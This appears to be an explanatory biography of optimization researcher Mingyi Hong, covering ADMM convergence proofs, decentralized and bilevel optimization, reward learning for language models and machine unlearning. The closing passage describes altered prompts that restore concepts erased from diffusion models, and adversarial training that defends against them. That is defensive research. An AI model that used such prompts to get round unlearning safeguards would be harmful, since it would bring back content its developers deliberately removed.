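# Mingyi Hong: optimization research, the Amazon Scholar role and the move into machine unlearning

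## Education, university posts and early work on splitting large problems, 2005 to 2017

Mingyi Hong is a professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of Minnesota who works on optimization, the mathematics of finding the choice that makes some quantity as small as possible. Since 2024 he has applied it to machine unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that chosen data or knowledge no longer shows in its behaviour, without retraining it from scratch. He is also an Amazon Scholar, an academic who works part-time on Amazon research while keeping a university post. The INFORMS Optimization Society gave him its Egon Balas Prize in 2025, according to the news page of his research group, the OptimAI Lab.

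For more than a decade before his unlearning papers, Hong worked mostly on problems too large, or too spread out, for one computer to solve in one piece. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) elected him a Fellow in its class of 2025 for contributions to optimization in signal processing, wireless communication and machine learning, as the University of Minnesota reported in *Professor Mingyi Hong elevated to IEEE Fellow*.

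### From Zhejiang to Minnesota

Hong grew up in China and earned his bachelor's degree at Zhejiang University in 2005. He moved to the United States for a master's degree at Stony Brook University in New York (2007) and a Ph.D. at the University of Virginia (2011). Iowa State University's profile *Mingyi Hong* gives these dates and lists his later posts at the University of Minnesota as postdoctoral researcher, research associate and research assistant professor.

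He reached the last of these in January 2014 and left that August to become an assistant professor of industrial and manufacturing systems engineering at Iowa State, according to the OptimAI Lab's dated record. In autumn 2017 he returned to Minnesota as an assistant professor of electrical and computer engineering. His personal page, the University of Minnesota's *Mingyi Hong*, still listed him as an associate professor in April 2026, and his faculty profile, also titled *Mingyi Hong*, listed him as a professor by September. He was probably promoted in the round that the regents considered on 5 May 2026, which appears in the docket for the University of Minnesota Board of Regents' *Board of Regents Special Meeting* (2026).

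### Valleys, slopes and constraints

An optimization problem has variables, which are the numbers to be chosen, and a loss, which is a formula that gives a single number for how bad each choice is. The gradient is the list of the loss's slopes, one for each variable, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Many large-scale methods repeatedly step in the opposite direction and stop at a stationary point, where the gradient is zero.

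How good a stationary point is depends on the shape of the loss. A loss is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. Every stationary point of a smooth convex loss is a global minimum, so going downhill is enough. A nonconvex loss may have many valleys. For example, the gradient of $x^4 - 2x^2 + x/2$ is zero at the floor of a deep valley near $-1$, at the floor of a shallower valley near $1$, and at the top of the hill between them. A downhill method that starts on the right settles in the shallower valley and cannot detect the deeper one. Finding the lowest valley is intractable for nonconvex problems in general, so theorems about them usually guarantee only a stationary point.

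Most practical problems also have constraints, or limits on the choices allowed. For example, a transmitter has a power budget, or two computers must end up with the same answer. With constraints, the gradient may not be zero even at the best allowed choice, because the moves that would lower the loss may not be allowed. "Stationary" in that setting means that, to a first approximation, no small allowed move lowers the loss.

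### Why the problems came from wireless networks

Hong's early papers are about radio. Part I of *Distributed Uplink Resource Allocation in Cognitive Radio Networks* (2011), which he wrote with Alfredo Garcia and S. G. Wilson, covers how devices sharing spectrum should each set their transmit power. Part II adds the choice of access point. At Minnesota he began working with Zhi-Quan Luo, an optimization researcher in the electrical and computer engineering department, and the two wrote a book chapter on the same kind of problem, *Signal Processing and Optimal Resource Allocation for the Interference Channel* (2012).

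The conflict is easy to write down. Suppose transmitter $k$ uses power $p_k$, its signal reaches its own receiver with strength $g_{kk}$, the signal of transmitter $j$ leaks into that receiver with strength $g_{jk}$, and the background noise is $\sigma^2$. A standard formula for the total data rate is

$$\sum_k \log_2\left(1+\frac{g_{kk}\,p_k}{\sigma^2+\sum_{j\neq k} g_{jk}\,p_j}\right).$$

Each transmitter's power appears in the numerator of its own term and in the denominator of every other transmitter's term, so maximizing the total is a nonconvex problem. Suppose there are two transmitters, all the strengths and the noise equal 1, and each transmitter can use at most 10 units of power. The total is highest, at about 3.46, when either one transmits at full power and the other stays silent. Halfway between these two solutions, both transmit at 5 and the total drops to about 1.75. In a convex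 problem, the midpoint between two best solutions is also a best solution.

The problem is also hard in practice, because each receiver measures its own channel, and sending all the measurements to one place takes time and bandwidth while the channels keep changing. Engineers therefore want a method in which every device works on its own piece of the problem and exchanges a few numbers with the others. In wireless engineering, Hong repeatedly met problems that were nonconvex, constrained and split among many agents, and they suited his mixed training. Iowa State University gave wireless networking as its example of a problem where he could combine electrical engineering with operations research.

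In these years Hong and his collaborators developed block successive upper-bound minimization, a framework that the University of Minnesota credits to Hong. The method updates one block of variables at a time. It replaces the difficult loss with a simpler function that equals the loss at the current point and lies above it everywhere else, then minimizes that function. Minimizing it therefore cannot increase the true loss. This deals with the nonconvexity, but it does not by itself make separate agents agree on a common answer.

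### How ADMM makes the parts agree

For agreement Hong turned to the alternating direction method of multipliers, or ADMM, which dates from the 1970s. Suppose $K$ agents each hold a private loss $g_k$, and they want the single $x$ that minimizes the sum of their losses plus a common term $h(x)$, for instance one that favours simple answers. ADMM gives each agent its own copy $x_k$ and adds a shared value $x_0$:

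$$\min\ \sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k(x_k)+h(x_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_k=x_0\ \text{ for every } k.$$

This is the consensus problem. The losses are now separate, and only the constraints tie the agents together. The next step moves those constraints into the formula, which produces the augmented Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_k g_k(x_k)+h(x_0)+\sum_k\langle y_k,\,x_k-x_0\rangle+\sum_k\frac{\rho_k}{2}\|x_k-x_0\|^2 .$$

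The multiplier $y_k$ acts as a price on agent $k$'s disagreement with the shared value, and $\rho_k$ is a penalty that makes large disagreements expensive whatever the price. Each round of ADMM then has three updates:

1. Every agent minimizes $\mathcal{L}$ over its own copy $x_k$, with the shared value and the prices held fixed. The agents can all do this at the same time.
2. The shared value moves to the minimizer of $\mathcal{L}$ over $x_0$. With equal penalties $\rho$ and no common term, this is the average of $x_k+y_k/\rho$.
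3. Each price changes in proportion to the disagreement that remains: $y_k \leftarrow y_k+\rho_k(x_k-x_0)$.

For example, two agents hold the numbers 1 and 5 and must agree on the $x$ that minimizes $\tfrac12(x-1)^2+\tfrac12(x-5)^2$. The answer is the average, 3. With a penalty of 1, an agent holding $a_k$ moves to $(a_k+x_0-y_k)/2$. The rounds, starting from zero, are as follows.

| Round | Agent holding 1 | Agent holding 5 | Shared value | Prices |
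|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | −1 and 1 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 2.75 | 2.25 | −1.5 and 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.375 | 2.875 | 2.625 | −1.75 and 1.75 |

The prices approach −2 and 2. At $x=3$ the agent holding 1 faces a slope of 2, which a price of −2 cancels exactly. The gap between the shared value and 3 halves every round, from 1.5 to 0.75 to 0.375. In optimization, a method converges linearly when its error stays below a sequence that shrinks by a fixed factor each round, as it does here.

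### More than two blocks

In *On the Linear Convergence of the Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers*, Hong and Luo (2012) studied ADMM when every loss is convex and the variables are split into any number of blocks, linked by a linear constraint $E_1x_1+\dots+E_Kx_K=q$. Earlier researchers had shown that ADMM reaches an optimal solution with two blocks, but their proofs of a linear rate generally needed at least one strongly convex loss, meaning one whose upward curvature never falls below some fixed positive amount. For three or more blocks, there was no general proof of convergence or of a rate, although the method did well in experiments and the question had been open for decades.

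Hong and Luo proved linear convergence for any number of blocks without assuming strong convexity, but their proof requires several other conditions. Each loss must be the sum of a nonsmooth part and an optional smooth part of a certain form. The nonsmooth part can be a function with a flat-sided graph or a penalty that statisticians use in LASSO and its grouped variants to push coefficients to zero. The allowed region for each block must be bounded and flat-sided, each matrix $E_k$ must have linearly independent columns, and the price update must use a small enough step $\alpha$ in place of $\rho$.

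The proof is difficult because neither natural measure of progress has to improve every round. The primal gap measures how far the variables are from minimizing the augmented Lagrangian at the current prices, and the dual gap measures how far the prices are from the best prices. A price update can make the primal gap worse, and an incomplete minimization can move the prices in the wrong direction. Hong and Luo showed that the sum of the gaps still falls. They used an error bound, an inequality stating that the distance from the current variables to the minimizers is at most a constant times the length of the method's latest step. When the variables are far from the minimizers, the steps must therefore be long, and long steps lower the sum by more than a small price update can raise it.

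The theorem requires a small step size $\alpha$, because the original form of ADMM can diverge on certain three-block problems. The safe range for $\alpha$ depends on the constant in the error bound. The proof shows that this constant exists but doesn't give its value, so users can't calculate a safe step size from the theorem. The theorem also doesn't cover the nuclear norm, which favours tables of data with a simple underlying pattern. This excludes robust principal component analysis, although Hong and Luo use it in their introduction to show why three blocks matter. For LASSO-type problems, which are common, the theorem proved convergence that had previously only been hoped for. *Mathematical Programming* accepted the paper in May 2016, almost four years after the first manuscript.

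### Convergence without convexity

Wireless problems are mostly nonconvex, and the theory for nonconvex problems was less developed. Engineers were already using ADMM on problems of this kind, such as matrix factorization and phase retrieval, with good results. The existing proofs assumed that the method's successive steps shrink to zero. That is most of what one would want to prove, and it can't be checked in advance. *Convergence Analysis of Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers* (Hong, Luo and Razaviyayn, 2014) removed the assumption for the consensus problem above and for sharing problems, in which agents make separate choices but a common cost depends on their total. Meisam Razaviyayn was a former officemate of Hong's at Minnesota.

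Their conditions concern only the problem and the penalty. The gradient of each $g_k$ may change by at most $L_k$ times the distance moved, the common term and the allowed region must be convex, and the total loss must be bounded below. The penalty must be large enough that $\rho_k\gamma_k>2L_k^2$ and $\rho_k\ge L_k$, where $\gamma_k$ measures how strongly the function agent $k$ minimizes curves upward once the penalty is added. In the worst case, $\gamma_k$ equals $\rho_k-L_k$, and these two inequalities reduce to $\rho_k>2L_k$.

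The proof follows from the order of the updates. In this paper the shared value moves before the agents do. An agent's new price then equals exactly minus the gradient of its loss at its new position, so a price can change by at most $L_k$ times the agent's move. Updating the price raises the augmented Lagrangian by at most $L_k^2/\rho_k$ times the square of that move, while the agent's minimization has already lowered it by at least $\gamma_k/2$ times the same square. With a large enough penalty the decrease wins in every round. The augmented Lagrangian also has a floor, so it must level off, and then the moves die out and the disagreements vanish with them. (In the two-agent example this order gives shared values of 0 and then 3. The jump to the exact answer is a quirk of those particular losses.)

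Every limit point of the method is therefore a stationary point of the consensus problem. If the allowed region is also closed and bounded, the whole sequence approaches the set of stationary points. The guaranteed speed is much lower than in the convex case. The number of rounds needed to bring a squared measure of error below $\epsilon$ grows in proportion to $1/\epsilon$, so making that measure ten times smaller may take ten times as many rounds. Under linear convergence, the same reduction takes only a fixed number of extra rounds.

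The theorem covers networks whose agents update in random order, or in any order that reaches each of them within a fixed number of rounds. In another version, each agent replaces its exact minimization with one easily computed step based on the gradient at the shared value, but the penalty must then exceed $7L_k$. A penalty that large keeps agents close to the shared value and can slow them down. For a particular reformulation of the sharing problem, Hong and colleagues proved convergence for any number of blocks, convex or not.

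Requiring a convex allowed region excludes many engineering problems, such as those with on-off choices. Harwood (2019), in *Analysis of the alternating direction method of multipliers for nonconvex problems*, later proved a local convergence result for nonconvex constraint sets when each agent finds only a local solution to its subproblem. Hong and colleagues did not have to account for merely local solutions, because their large penalty makes every agent's subproblem strongly convex, so it has a single minimum.

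With Tsung-Hui Chang and Xiangfeng Wang, Hong developed an inexact consensus ADMM for networks of agents, in which each step takes little computation. Their paper won a 2021 best paper award from the IEEE Signal Processing Society. The University of Minnesota, Hong's employer, calls the method a benchmark for energy management in smart grids and for problems in wireless communication and large-scale machine learning.

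## Distributed, bilevel and reward-learning research at Minnesota since 2017

In the consensus form of ADMM, every agent compares its answer with one shared value, which in practice requires a central computer. After returning to Minnesota, Hong worked on networks without one. Each of $M$ machines holds different data, so its loss is also different and possibly nonconvex, and it exchanges messages only with its neighbours. The goal is still to find a single $x$ that suits all the machines.

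### A speed limit for networks without a centre

Sun and Hong (2018), in *Distributed Non-Convex First-Order Optimization and Information Processing*, asked how fast any method could solve this problem. They considered methods in which each machine sends its current answer to its neighbours once per round. It then forms a new answer as a linear combination of the messages it has received, its own earlier answers and its own earlier gradients. For every such method, they proved, there is a problem and a network on which the number of rounds is at least proportional to

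$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\xi}}\cdot\frac{\bar L}{\epsilon}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the target for a squared error that includes both the average gradient and the disagreement between neighbours, and $\bar L$ measures how quickly the machines' gradients can change. The spectral gap $\xi$, which lies between 0 and 1, depends on how the machines are connected. It equals 1 if every machine is linked to every other, and is of the order of $1/M^2$ if they form a line.

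The proof constructs a bad case on a line of $M$ machines. The loss has $T$ coordinates, all starting at zero, and each one has zero slope until the coordinate before it has moved. After the first coordinate, the even-numbered ones can start moving only at machines in the first third of the line, and the odd-numbered ones only at machines in the last third. Information about each move must therefore cross the middle third, which takes about $M/3$ rounds, before the next coordinate can start. The error stays above the target as long as any coordinate is still at zero. Sun and Hong scaled the loss so that $T$ grows in proportion to $1/\epsilon$, which makes the total number of rounds grow as $M/\epsilon$.

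Their method, xFILTER, matches the bound up to logarithmic factors. It builds on polynomial filtering, in which machines mix their neighbours' answers over repeated rounds, with weights chosen to shrink disagreement quickly. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 100 machines in a line need about 100 times as many rounds as a central computer running gradient descent, and 100 machines in a square grid need about 10 times as many. In the worst case, then, the only way to reduce the number of rounds for machines in a line is to connect them better. The bound on gradient computations is lower, at $\bar L/\epsilon$ with no network factor, so machines may be able to compute fewer gradients by exchanging several messages for each one.

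### Opposed objectives

The machines in a network share a goal. In a min–max problem, one set of variables minimizes a loss while another set maximizes it:

$$\min_x\max_y f(x,y).$$

For example, $x$ may be the parameters of an image classifier and $y$ the changes an attacker makes to the images. With Ioannis Tsaknakis and Shuzhong Zhang, Hong studied a seemingly easy class of these problems, in which a linear constraint links the two sides' variables. They proved that the class is NP-hard, and researchers believe that no efficient method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem. They then derived easier approximate versions and tested the resulting algorithms on network interdiction, where one side tries to disrupt the other's use of a network.

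### Bilevel problems and the lower level's response

In bilevel optimization the second set of variables has an objective of its own, which need not be the opposite of the first:

$$\min_x\ \ell(x)=f\bigl(x,y^*(x)\bigr)\quad\text{where}\quad y^*(x)=\arg\min_y g(x,y).$$

The upper level chooses $x$, and the lower level finds the $y$ that minimizes $g$ for that $x$. One example is cleaning a dataset with wrong labels. The upper level assigns a weight to each training example, the lower level trains a classifier on the weighted examples, and the upper level evaluates the weights by the classifier's performance on separate validation data.

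A change in $x$ affects the upper loss directly, and also indirectly by moving $y^*(x)$. To find the indirect effect, note that $\nabla_y g=0$ at the lower level's solution, whatever $x$ is. Differentiating that equation gives the rate at which $y^*$ moves with $x$, and the chain rule then gives

$$\nabla\ell(x)=\nabla_x f-\nabla^2_{xy}g\,\bigl[\nabla^2_{yy}g\bigr]^{-1}\nabla_y f,$$

with everything evaluated at $y=y^*(x)$. The matrix $\nabla^2_{yy}g$, called the Hessian, holds the second derivatives of $g$ in $y$. In an unconstrained min–max problem the second term vanishes, because $\nabla_y f$ is zero where $y$ maximizes $f$. In other bilevel problems it can decide the answer.

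If the upper-level loss is $f=(y-3)^2+x^2$ and the lower-level loss is $g=(y-2x)^2$, minimizing $g$ over $y$ gives $y=2x$. The upper-level loss is then $(2x-3)^2+x^2$, which has its minimum of 1.8 at $x=1.2$ and $y=2.4$. The formula gives the same result. The mixed second derivative of $g$ is $-4$ and its second derivative in $y$ is $2$, so the gradient is $2x+4(y-3)$, which is zero at that point. A method that ignored how $y$ depends on $x$ would use only the direct slope, $2x$, and stop at $x=0$ and $y=0$, where the loss is 9.

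This is easy with one variable on each level. In machine learning the lower level may have millions of variables, and the Hessian has as many rows and columns. The data are also too large to use in full at every step, so methods use noisy estimates of the gradients from a few random samples. Finally, the computer can only approximate $y^*(x)$, because it is the result of an optimization.

### Faster methods for two levels

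An earlier method ran a double loop, improving $y$ many times before each step in $x$. *A Two-Timescale Stochastic Algorithm Framework for Bilevel Optimization* (Hong, Wai and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a single loop that updates both levels in every iteration. The lower level takes larger steps than the upper one so that $y$ can track $y^*(x)$, which changes slowly. If the upper loss is nonconvex and the run lasts $K$ iterations, the upper step size is proportional to $K^{-3/5}$ and the lower one to $K^{-2/5}$. For a million iterations, the upper step size is about 16 times smaller than the lower one, ignoring constants.

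The method also avoids inverting the Hessian by approximating its inverse with a truncated series. For a number $a$ between 0 and 1, $1/a$ equals $1+(1-a)+(1-a)^2+\dots$, and a similar series gives the inverse of a suitably scaled matrix. The error from truncation shrinks exponentially with the number of terms, and each extra term only requires multiplying a matrix by a vector. Hong and colleagues also applied their analysis to actor–critic reinforcement learning, in which an "actor" (the upper level) chooses actions and a "critic" (the lower level) estimates how good they are.

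Small upper steps make for slow progress. Khanduri, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization via Double-Momentum*, reduced the noise instead, which let both levels take steps of similar size. Their method, SUSTAIN, keeps a running gradient estimate $h_t$ for each level. For the lower level, with $z_t$ standing for the current pair $(x_t,y_t)$ and $\zeta_t$ for the new sample, the update is

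$$h_t=\nabla_y g(z_t;\zeta_t)+(1-\eta_t)\bigl(h_{t-1}-\nabla_y g(z_{t-1};\zeta_t)\bigr).$$

The rule evaluates the same sample at the new point and the old one. When $\eta_t$ is small, most of the sample's noise cancels, so updating the old estimate adds only a small error. The upper level uses the same rule with an estimate of $\nabla\ell$.

The table shows how many samples each method needs to bring the squared gradient of a nonconvex upper loss below $\epsilon$, leaving out logarithmic factors.

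| Method | Upper-level samples | Lower-level samples | Increase for an $\epsilon$ ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier double loop | $\epsilon^{-2}$ | $\epsilon^{-3}$ | 100 times and 1,000 times |
| Two-timescale | $\epsilon^{-5/2}$ | $\epsilon^{-5/2}$ | about 316 times |
| Double-momentum | $\epsilon^{-3/2}$ | $\epsilon^{-3/2}$ | about 32 times |

The double-momentum rate equals the best known rate for ordinary single-level problems, so by this measure the second level adds almost no extra work. Khanduri and colleagues called the rate "near-optimal" because they had no matching lower bound for bilevel problems, a question they left open. In their experiments on learning to recognize new image classes from five examples each, they used variants the theorem doesn't cover, taking ten or twenty lower-level steps for every upper-level step. The best variants used Adam, a popular rule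 for adapting step sizes, for which they had no guarantee.

### What the assumptions exclude

Both methods assume that the lower-level objective is strongly convex and that $y$ is unconstrained, so $y^*(x)$ is unique and varies smoothly with $x$, and the Hessian is invertible. Both analyses also assume that the relevant derivatives are Lipschitz continuous.

One constraint is enough to make this fail. If the lower level in the example above must keep $y$ at 2 or less, $y^*$ follows $2x$ up to $x=1$ and then stays at 2. The upper loss has slope $-2$ just to the left of $x=1$ and slope $2$ just to the right. Its minimum is at $x=1$, where the gradient doesn't exist. If the lower-level objective is linear, as when customers respond to a seller's prices by buying the cheapest permitted combination, its second derivatives are all zero, so the matrix of second derivatives can't be inverted.

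In January 2025 Hong announced a barrier method, developed with Xiaotian Jiang, Jiaxiang Li and Zhang, for strongly convex and linear lower levels whose constraints depend on $x$. A barrier is a term that grows without limit as $y$ approaches the edge of the allowed region, which keeps the solution inside and smooths such corners. A paper in April 2025 used random perturbations to handle linear constraints. In May 2026 the OptimAI-Lab released a study of the regularity assumptions, or conditions of good behaviour, that theorems about constrained lower levels rely on.

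Nonconvex lower levels are harder still. If $g=(y^2-1)^2-xy$, the minimizer $y^*$ jumps from about $-1$ to about $1$ as $x$ goes from negative to positive. Hong, Jiang, Li and Zhang studied nonconvex lower levels in September 2025, in *A Correspondence-Driven Approach for Bilevel Decision-making with Nonconvex Lower-Level Problems*. Neural networks have nonconvex losses, including the language models that Hong's group trains with its bilevel unlearning method, BLUR, so the 2020 and 2021 theorems don't generally apply when the lower level trains a neural network.

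### Inferring rewards from demonstrations

In some bilevel problems, the lower level can be solved exactly with a formula, and Hong's group came to language models through one of these. In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns a high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward that would explain an expert's demonstrations. Hong worked on it with Siliang Zeng, Chenliang Li and Alfredo Garcia, his co-author on the early radio papers.

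A language model's policy is the probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ that it gives to each response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Supervised fine-tuning, the usual way to learn from demonstrations, raises the probability of responses written by people. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, proposed learning a reward $r_\theta$ from the same responses:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb E\bigl[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\bigr]\quad\text{where}\quad\pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_\pi[r_\theta]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

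The lower level finds the best policy for a given reward. The KL term, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The upper level adjusts the reward until that policy makes the human responses likely.

The best policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r_\theta/\beta}$ and divides by a total, $Z$, so that the probabilities sum to 1. Computing $Z$ would mean adding up every possible response. However, $\log Z$ is also the highest value the lower level can reach, divided by $\beta$. Substituting that turns the bilevel problem into a min–max problem:

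$$\max_\theta\min_\pi\ \mathbb E\left[\frac{r_\theta(x,y)-r_\theta(x,\tilde y)}{\beta}+\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\right].$$

Here $y$ is a human response and $\tilde y$ is one that the model generates. Training raises the reward of $y$ relative to that of $\tilde y$ and does not require a Hessian.

Li and colleagues argued that this also preserves more of what the original model knows. Suppose there are three equally likely responses and the only demonstration is the third. Supervised fine-tuning gives that response all the probability. If rewards must lie between 0 and $2\beta$, the bilevel version gives it about 79% and each of the others about 11%. Without that limit, the best-fitting reward in this example would keep growing and the two methods would end with the same probabilities.

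Their less compute-intensive algorithm, IRFT, needs no separate reward model, because the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ determines the reward up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. It includes the existing method SPIN as a special case, and the main difference is how often the model generates new responses to compare with the human ones. Li and colleagues tested both on a supervised fine-tuned model with seven billion parameters, using 50,000 training conversations. Each run in the table below made four passes through the data in total. The last column averages six tests, three of which the table shows.

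| Times the model generated new responses | Maths (GSM8K) | Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | Knowledge (MMLU) | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.92 | 34.07 | 58.86 | 59.48 |
| 2 (SPIN) | 35.56 | 36.56 | 57.82 | 61.02 |
| 10 | 34.34 | 36.84 | 57.72 | 61.03 |
| 16 | 32.52 | 35.55 | 58.77 | 60.25 |

Comparing human responses with the model's own raised the average by about 1.5 points, although the knowledge score fell by about one point. The experiment gives little reason to generate more often than SPIN does, since ten rounds beat two by only 0.01 points and sixteen did worse. The theory guarantees only that the algorithms approach a stationary point, and Li and colleagues noted that it is unclear what policy that point represents.

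### Alignment as an inverse problem

Zeng, Viano, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial for *IEEE Signal Processing Magazine*, that alignment, or getting a model to produce what people want, resembles reconstructing a signal from measurements. The measurements are human choices, and the unknown signal is the reward behind them. Researchers had long used models of such choices to study perception and urban transport.

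In the standard model, a person prefers response $y$ to $y'$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))})$. A lead of 1 in reward gives a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Reinforcement learning from human feedback fits a reward to people's comparisons using this formula, then trains the model to earn that reward while staying close to a reference model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward. It rewrites the reward difference in terms of the best policy:

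$$r(y)-r(y')=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}.$$

The total $Z$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels. Zeng and colleagues therefore present DPO as a bilevel problem too, in which the upper level fits human preferences and the lower level finds the best policy for the reward.

The analogy with signal reconstruction has limits. Preferences don't determine a unique reward, because adding the same amount to the reward of every response leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The formula for the best policy also assumes that the model can represent any policy. For supervised fine-tuning, the available guarantees assume that training reaches the exact minimum of the loss, which it can't do for nonconvex models. Zeng and colleagues knew of no study of how the resulting errors affect performance.

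### Prizes

Hong won the 2025 Egon Balas Prize, which the INFORMS Optimization Society awards each year for contributions to optimization (University of Minnesota, *Professor Mingyi Hong awarded 2025 Egon Balas Prize by INFORMS Optimization Society*). The society's citation, *2025 Egon Balas Prize* (2025), credits him with resolving long-standing questions about ADMM, establishing how much work stochastic bilevel problems require, and clarifying the structure of min–max problems. It also lists AI alignment among the applications his research has shaped. He is also an IEEE Fellow and won a best paper award for the inexact consensus ADMM. The IEEE Signal Processing Society gave him its Pierre-Simon Laplace Early Career Technical Achievement Award at its 2023 conference and a second best paper award for work on training neural networks to manage wireless interference.

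## How work with Sijia Liu and Amazon led to unlearning, 2018 to 2025

Hong came to machine unlearning partly through research for Amazon and partly through Sijia Liu, who runs the OPTML group at Michigan State University and took up the subject before Hong did. Hong and Liu first worked together on the optimizers that train neural networks.

### From Adam to adversarial training

Liu joined the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab in January 2018 and moved to Michigan State three years later, according to Liu's curriculum vitae. What is probably his first paper with Hong appeared in August 2018. In it, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *On the Convergence of A Class of Adam-Type Algorithms for Non-Convex Optimization*, studied Adam and its relatives, which update the variables by

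$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\alpha_t\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}}.$$

Here $m_t$ is a running average of past gradients and $\hat v_t$ summarizes their squares, separately for each variable. The effective step size is $\alpha_t/\sqrt{\hat v_t}$, so variables with small past gradients take larger steps. Engineers used Adam widely, but other researchers had shown that it can fail to converge even on convex problems.

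Chen and colleagues proved that a method of this type reaches a stationary point of a nonconvex loss if its effective step sizes don't vary too much and its steps don't overshoot too far in total. Their bound on the squared gradient after $T$ steps is of the order of $\log T/\sqrt T$, so, ignoring the logarithm, making it ten times smaller takes 100 times as many steps. The theorem covers AMSGrad, a variant of Adam in which $\hat v_t$ can never decrease, but gives no such general guarantee for Adam itself. In one of their examples of overshooting, the loss near zero is $100x^2$, whose slope is $200x$, so plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 jumps from $x$ to $-x$ and back forever.

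By 2020 Liu and Hong were also working on gradient-free methods for min–max problems. These methods estimate a slope by changing the variables slightly and measuring how the loss changes. They suit models that an outsider can query but not inspect. In 2022 Liu and Hong turned to bilevel optimization. They used it in one paper for adversarial training, which trains a classifier on inputs that an attacker has altered, and in another for pruning, where the upper level chooses which network weights to keep and the lower level retrains them. They presented a tutorial on bilevel methods at the AAAI conference in February 2023 and tutorials on gradient-free methods in 2024.

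By then, Liu was publishing on unlearning without Hong. His group showed in 2023 that pruning a model first can make unlearning easier, and he won a 2024 Amazon Research Award for a project on unlearning in generative AI.

### The Amazon role

Hong's own work with Amazon goes back at least to 2023, when the NeurIPS conference accepted a paper he wrote with researchers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) on language models that read very long texts. AWS gave him a research award in January 2024 for work on optimizing language models, according to his news page.

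The same page doesn't give the date he became an Amazon Scholar. He probably held the post by October 2024, when he released an unlearning paper with colleagues at Amazon AGI, the company's group for general-purpose models. That paper, *Unlearning as multi-task optimization* (Bu, Jin and colleagues, 2024), lists Hong as an Amazon Scholar and describes the research as work performed at Amazon. Two other professors on the paper, Kai-Wei Chang and Volkan Cevher, were also Amazon Scholars, and Xiaomeng Jin contributed as an Amazon intern.

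Hong was still an Amazon Scholar in mid-2025, according to his speaker biography for ICCOPT, a conference on continuous optimization. His 2025 papers on relearning and on BLUR list Amazon among his affiliations, but Leak@k, a later paper on testing unlearned models, does not. The omission is weak evidence that the role has ended, since he may list Amazon only on work he does for the company.

### The standard objective and NPO

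Most unlearning methods for language models minimize a weighted sum of two losses over the model's parameters $\theta$:

$$\min_\theta\ \ell_f(\theta)+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta).$$

The forget loss $\ell_f$ is low when the model no longer reproduces the forget set, the data whose influence is to be removed. The retain loss $\ell_r$ is usually the ordinary training loss on a retain set, data chosen to preserve the model's other abilities. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two losses.

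The simplest forget loss is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed, which turns gradient descent into gradient ascent. This loss has no lower bound. Cutting the probability of a forgotten answer from one in a million to one in a trillion lowers the loss as much as cutting it from one to one in a million did, and the updates soon damage the rest of what the model learned. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that the model's general usefulness quickly falls to zero and its answers become gibberish.

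Their remedy, NPO, adapts direct preference optimization. It treats each answer in the forget set as the rejected response of a pair and leaves out the preferred one:

$$\ell_f(\theta)=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb E\left[\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right)\right],\qquad r=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before unlearning. This loss cannot fall below zero. Differentiating it gives the gradient-ascent update for each answer, multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. With $\beta=1$, the multiplier is 1 at the start, 0.18 once the answer's probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value, and 0.02 at a hundredth. An answer the model has already forgotten therefore has little effect on the parameters. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the multiplier stays near 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

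Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a benchmark of biographies of 200 fictitious authors. Combined with a retain loss, NPO was the first method to forget half the data with reasonable results, while earlier methods struggled to forget a tenth. Hong had no part in NPO, but it became the baseline for his work on language models.

### Erasing a concept from an image generator

Hong and Liu's first joint unlearning paper, from May 2024, is about diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image by removing a little noise at each step. The model uses the current image $x_t$ and a prompt $c$ to predict the noise to remove, written $\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid c)$.

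An existing method called ESD erases a concept by changing the model's prediction for its prompt, $c$. With the strength used in this paper, the new target is $2\epsilon_0(x_t\mid\varnothing)-\epsilon_0(x_t\mid c)$, where $\epsilon_0$ is the original model's prediction and $\varnothing$ is an empty prompt. This target is as far from the empty-prompt prediction as the original prediction was, but on the opposite side. ESD works on ordinary prompts, but slightly altered prompts can often bring the concept back.

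Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, made the altered prompt part of training. Their method, AdvUnlearn, is a bilevel problem. The lower level looks for a prompt $c^*$, close to the erased concept $c_e$, that best restores what the original model would have drawn. The upper level changes the model so that this prompt fails too:

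$$\min_\theta\ \ell_u(\theta,c^*)\quad\text{where}\quad c^*=\arg\min_{c'\text{ near }c_e}\ \ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta,c').$$

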